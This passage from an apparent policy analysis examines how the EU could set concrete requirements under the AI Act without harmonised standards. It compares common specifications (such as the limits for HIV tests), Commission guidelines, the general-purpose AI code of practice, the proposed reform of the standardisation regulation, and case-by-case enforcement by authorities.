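Industry dislikes this option. EGMF, which represents makers of garden machinery, signed a joint statement against a wider bill on common specifications, warning of a parallel system that departs from ISO and IEC standards. That concern matters less for the AI Act's quality management rules than for a lawnmower sold on three continents, because the Commission had already found the international standard unsuitable for those rules. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), raises the more practical problem of unsettled copyright. ISO could object if the Commission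 copied a test method from an ISO standard into a law that anyone can read for free. The bill would amend seven product regulations and was still under negotiation in March 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

### How the EU set limits for HIV tests

Common specifications have set numerical requirements for at least one kind of product, HIV tests. An HIV test sorts blood samples into positive and negative, much as a classifier sorts images. Its sensitivity is the share of infected samples that it detects, and its specificity is the share of uninfected samples that it correctly reports as negative. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) sets minimum values for both and specifies how many samples to test.

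| Kind of antibody test | Infected samples, at least | Result required on them | Blood donor samples, at least | Specificity required on them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First test in a laboratory | 400 HIV-1 and 100 HIV-2 | All positive | 5,000 | 99.5% |
| Rapid first test | 400 HIV-1 and 100 HIV-2 | All positive | 1,000 | 99% |
| Confirmatory test | 200 HIV-1 and 100 HIV-2 | None negative | 200 | No false positives |

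A laboratory test is therefore allowed up to 25 false alarms among 5,000 donors, but no misses among 500 infected samples. If those samples are independent, a perfect score means that the miss rate is probably below 0.6%, by the 3/n rule. The limit on misses is stricter because a missed infection could reach a patient through a transfusion, while a false alarm leads to a confirmatory test.

The specifications also limit the manufacturer's choice of samples. The 500 infected samples must include at least three of every available HIV-1 subtype. Donor samples must be consecutive donations from at least two donation centres. The manufacturer must also try the test on samples likely to give a wrong result, such as blood from pregnant women or from people with related infections. A manufacturer therefore can't pass by testing only easy cases, as makers of hip implants could.

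Some parts are vaguer, such as the requirement that each test match the "state of the art" in detecting very early infections, which leaves room for argument. But the main limits meet all three criteria for a meaningful requirement. Two assessors can count the errors, a test that misses one of the 500 infected samples fails, and fewer missed infections mean fewer people unknowingly infect others.

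The Commission adopted these specifications because no harmonised standards existed for the relevant requirements. It consulted the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national authorities, and a committee of member states gave its opinion. Manufacturers could object to the specifications but could not block them. MedTech Dive reports that the trade association MedTech Europe called some requirements unfeasible because certain samples were very hard to find, and that the Commission kept disputed parts anyway. In a consensus committee, the same objection could have removed the numerical requirements. The industry may still have been right about the rarest samples, and a rule that nobody can carry out keeps good tests off the market as well as bad ones.

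The Commission was updating rules from 2002, the *Common Technical Specifications (CTS) for in vitro diagnostic medical devices*, which already required minimum sensitivity and specificity. It still gave manufacturers two years before the new version became compulsory. If the Commission adopted AI specifications in late 2027 and allowed the same transition, they would not become compulsory until late 2029.

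The approach suits HIV tests because each has one purpose and follow-up tests can settle whether a sample is infected. Some AI systems, such as face recognition, are similar. A tester can know for certain whether two photographs show the same person, so the Commission could set error limits and specify how many faces of each age group, sex and skin colour must be tested. For recruitment software, no follow-up test can establish who deserved an interview. The Commission could limit arbitrary changes in the software's decisions, but it would have as much trouble as JTC 21 setting a minimum accuracy.

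The HIV specifications also offer a precedent for human oversight. Before selling a test for home use, the manufacturer must have at least 100 lay people read a range of results, including faint positives and invalid ones, and compare their readings with a professional's. The specifications set no minimum rate of agreement, but they do set a minimum number of participants and specify the kinds of result, which is more than IEC 62366-1 does for medical devices in general.

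### Guidelines and sector standards

Guidelines are easier to issue because they only explain how the European Commission reads the law. The Commission has published guidelines on which AI practices the Act prohibits and what counts as an AI system. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (June 2026) describes draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The July amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 to help makers of regulated products fit the AI requirements into their existing procedures. The Commission must publish a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, but the amendment removed its power to make the template binding.

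Guidelines could include detailed examples, such as a complete robustness test for CV-sorting software. An inspector would probably follow the example, and a small company could copy it. But following guidelines gives a company no presumption of conformity, and a court can read the law differently. Guidelines are therefore most useful for explaining vague terms to companies that are unlikely to dispute the explanation.

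The July amendment also requires the Commission to request joint standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and a product law. This could finally produce limits for AI in products such as medical devices. It does not help with AI used in recruitment, education or credit, because no product law covers those uses.

The EU organised the work differently for the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of connected products. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission requested a set of standards in February 2025, and the first appeared 21 months later, in November 2026. EN 18286 took more than three years from the first request. The first cybersecurity standard is as general as the AI ones, but more than 30 others are in preparation, including detailed ones for products such as door locks,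 routers and password managers. If these are published, they will support the case for requesting sector standards from the start. None had been published by mid-November, so the comparison shows only that the first general standard came faster.

### The code for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, which can perform many different tasks. For these models, the EU used a code of practice written by people outside the standards bodies. The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups could take part.

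| | Code for general-purpose models | EN 18286 on quality management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | 13 independent experts | Experts in JTC 21, mostly appointed by national bodies |
| Time | About nine months, ending July 2025 | More than three years from the first request |
| Openness | Three public drafts before the final text | One public draft, earlier versions confidential |
| Approval | Commission and member states assess it | National standards bodies vote, then the Commission decides on citation |
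| Legal effect | Companies may rely on it, but without presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models was two months late, but it was ready before the rules for these models began to apply in August 2025. The European Parliament notes that the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, and that the Commission had not requested standards for these models by October 2026. A company that follows the code has less protection in a dispute than one that follows harmonised standards, because the code does not give it a legal presumption of conformity.

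Faster and more open drafting did not remove vague wording. The code's Commitment 8 tells companies to assign four responsibilities for managing severe risks, give the people concerned enough resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". The commitment still needed interpretation in October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. A checklist should help assessors agree on who is responsible for what, but they would still struggle to agree on whether a company's culture is healthy.

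Commitment 8 is only one part of the code, and it concerns how a company organises itself, which is hard to quantify in any document. Still, the experience suggests that consensus among national bodies is not the only cause of soft requirements, because independent experts also write them when the law is general and there is no accepted measure.

The method would be harder to copy for high-risk systems. The AI Office can talk to each of the few large companies that make the leading general-purpose models, but far more companies sell software for recruitment, education or credit, and many of them would never hear about the drafting. The Act also gives codes a defined role only for general-purpose models and for labelling AI-generated content.

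### Reforming the system

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace Regulation 1025/2012, the law on European standardisation. According to The Brussels Times, the proposal should cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Its main changes are:

- clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests, and clearer rules on when it may use common specifications
- wider use of technical specifications from outside the system, and of interim results
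- a role for other standards organisations if the need is urgent or highly specialised
- stronger duties to include small firms, civil society and academics
- free access to standards written under EU law

Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software. She argues that the present law has adapted poorly to fast-moving technology, particularly software. The proposed role for other organisations could help with AI if it let a research institute that already runs robustness tests turn them into a standard. It could also let companies steer work to whichever organisation sets the least demanding requirements, unless the Commission checks all the results equally strictly.

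The consumer organisation ANEC proposes replacing the outside consultants with a permanent multidisciplinary team within the Commission, according to CEN and CENELEC's summary, *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. This may improve quality more than the faster timetable would, because reviewers would gain experience across many standards. ANEC also warns that speed must not make the process less inclusive.

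The European Commission planned to revise the New Legislative Framework and the market surveillance rules at the same time, in a package called the European Product Act, according to *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* by KAN, a German commission. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* reports that Brussels considers the Framework outdated and counts slow standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the single market. As The Brussels Times describes it, the October announcement covers only the standardisation law.

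The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal. Even if they do so quickly, it will come too late for the standards due in 2027. Standards take four years on average, so one that the Commission requested in January 2028 would arrive in 2032.

### Deciding case by case

If no standard is ready in December 2027, the law still applies. A provider of exam-scoring software must make the software appropriately accurate and robust and show this in its technical documentation. The authorities, and eventually the courts, decide whether the provider has succeeded.

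The provider can still gather what evidence it can by following an uncited standard or a draft, comparing its system's error rate with that of human examiners, or hiring a laboratory. But unlike makers of medical devices, it has no mature standards or notified body to guide it, and it may learn what "appropriate" means only when an authority objects.

An authority that decides case by case can judge a specific product in a specific use, which a horizontal standard can't do. It might accept a 5% error rate in a practice exam and reject 2% in an exam that decides university places. But an authority in one country could accept software that an authority in another orders the company to change. The AI Office will avoid some of this inconsistency by supervising many systems built by the same company as their underlying model. It won't supervise most recruitment software, unless the company or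 its group also developed the model.

This approach also depends on authorities with enough staff to investigate, and legislators cited delays in setting up those authorities as a reason for postponing the law. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can help by requesting a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. An equality body that received complaints from older applicants could ask for the provider's test results by age group.

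The authorities don't have to wait for a committee to agree on tests. When the excavator standard lost its presumption of conformity on visibility, they agreed on five criteria of their own. For recruitment software, they could begin by publishing a set of paired applications that differ only in details such as page layout. A provider could dispute the result in court, but it would know in advance what the inspector would measure.
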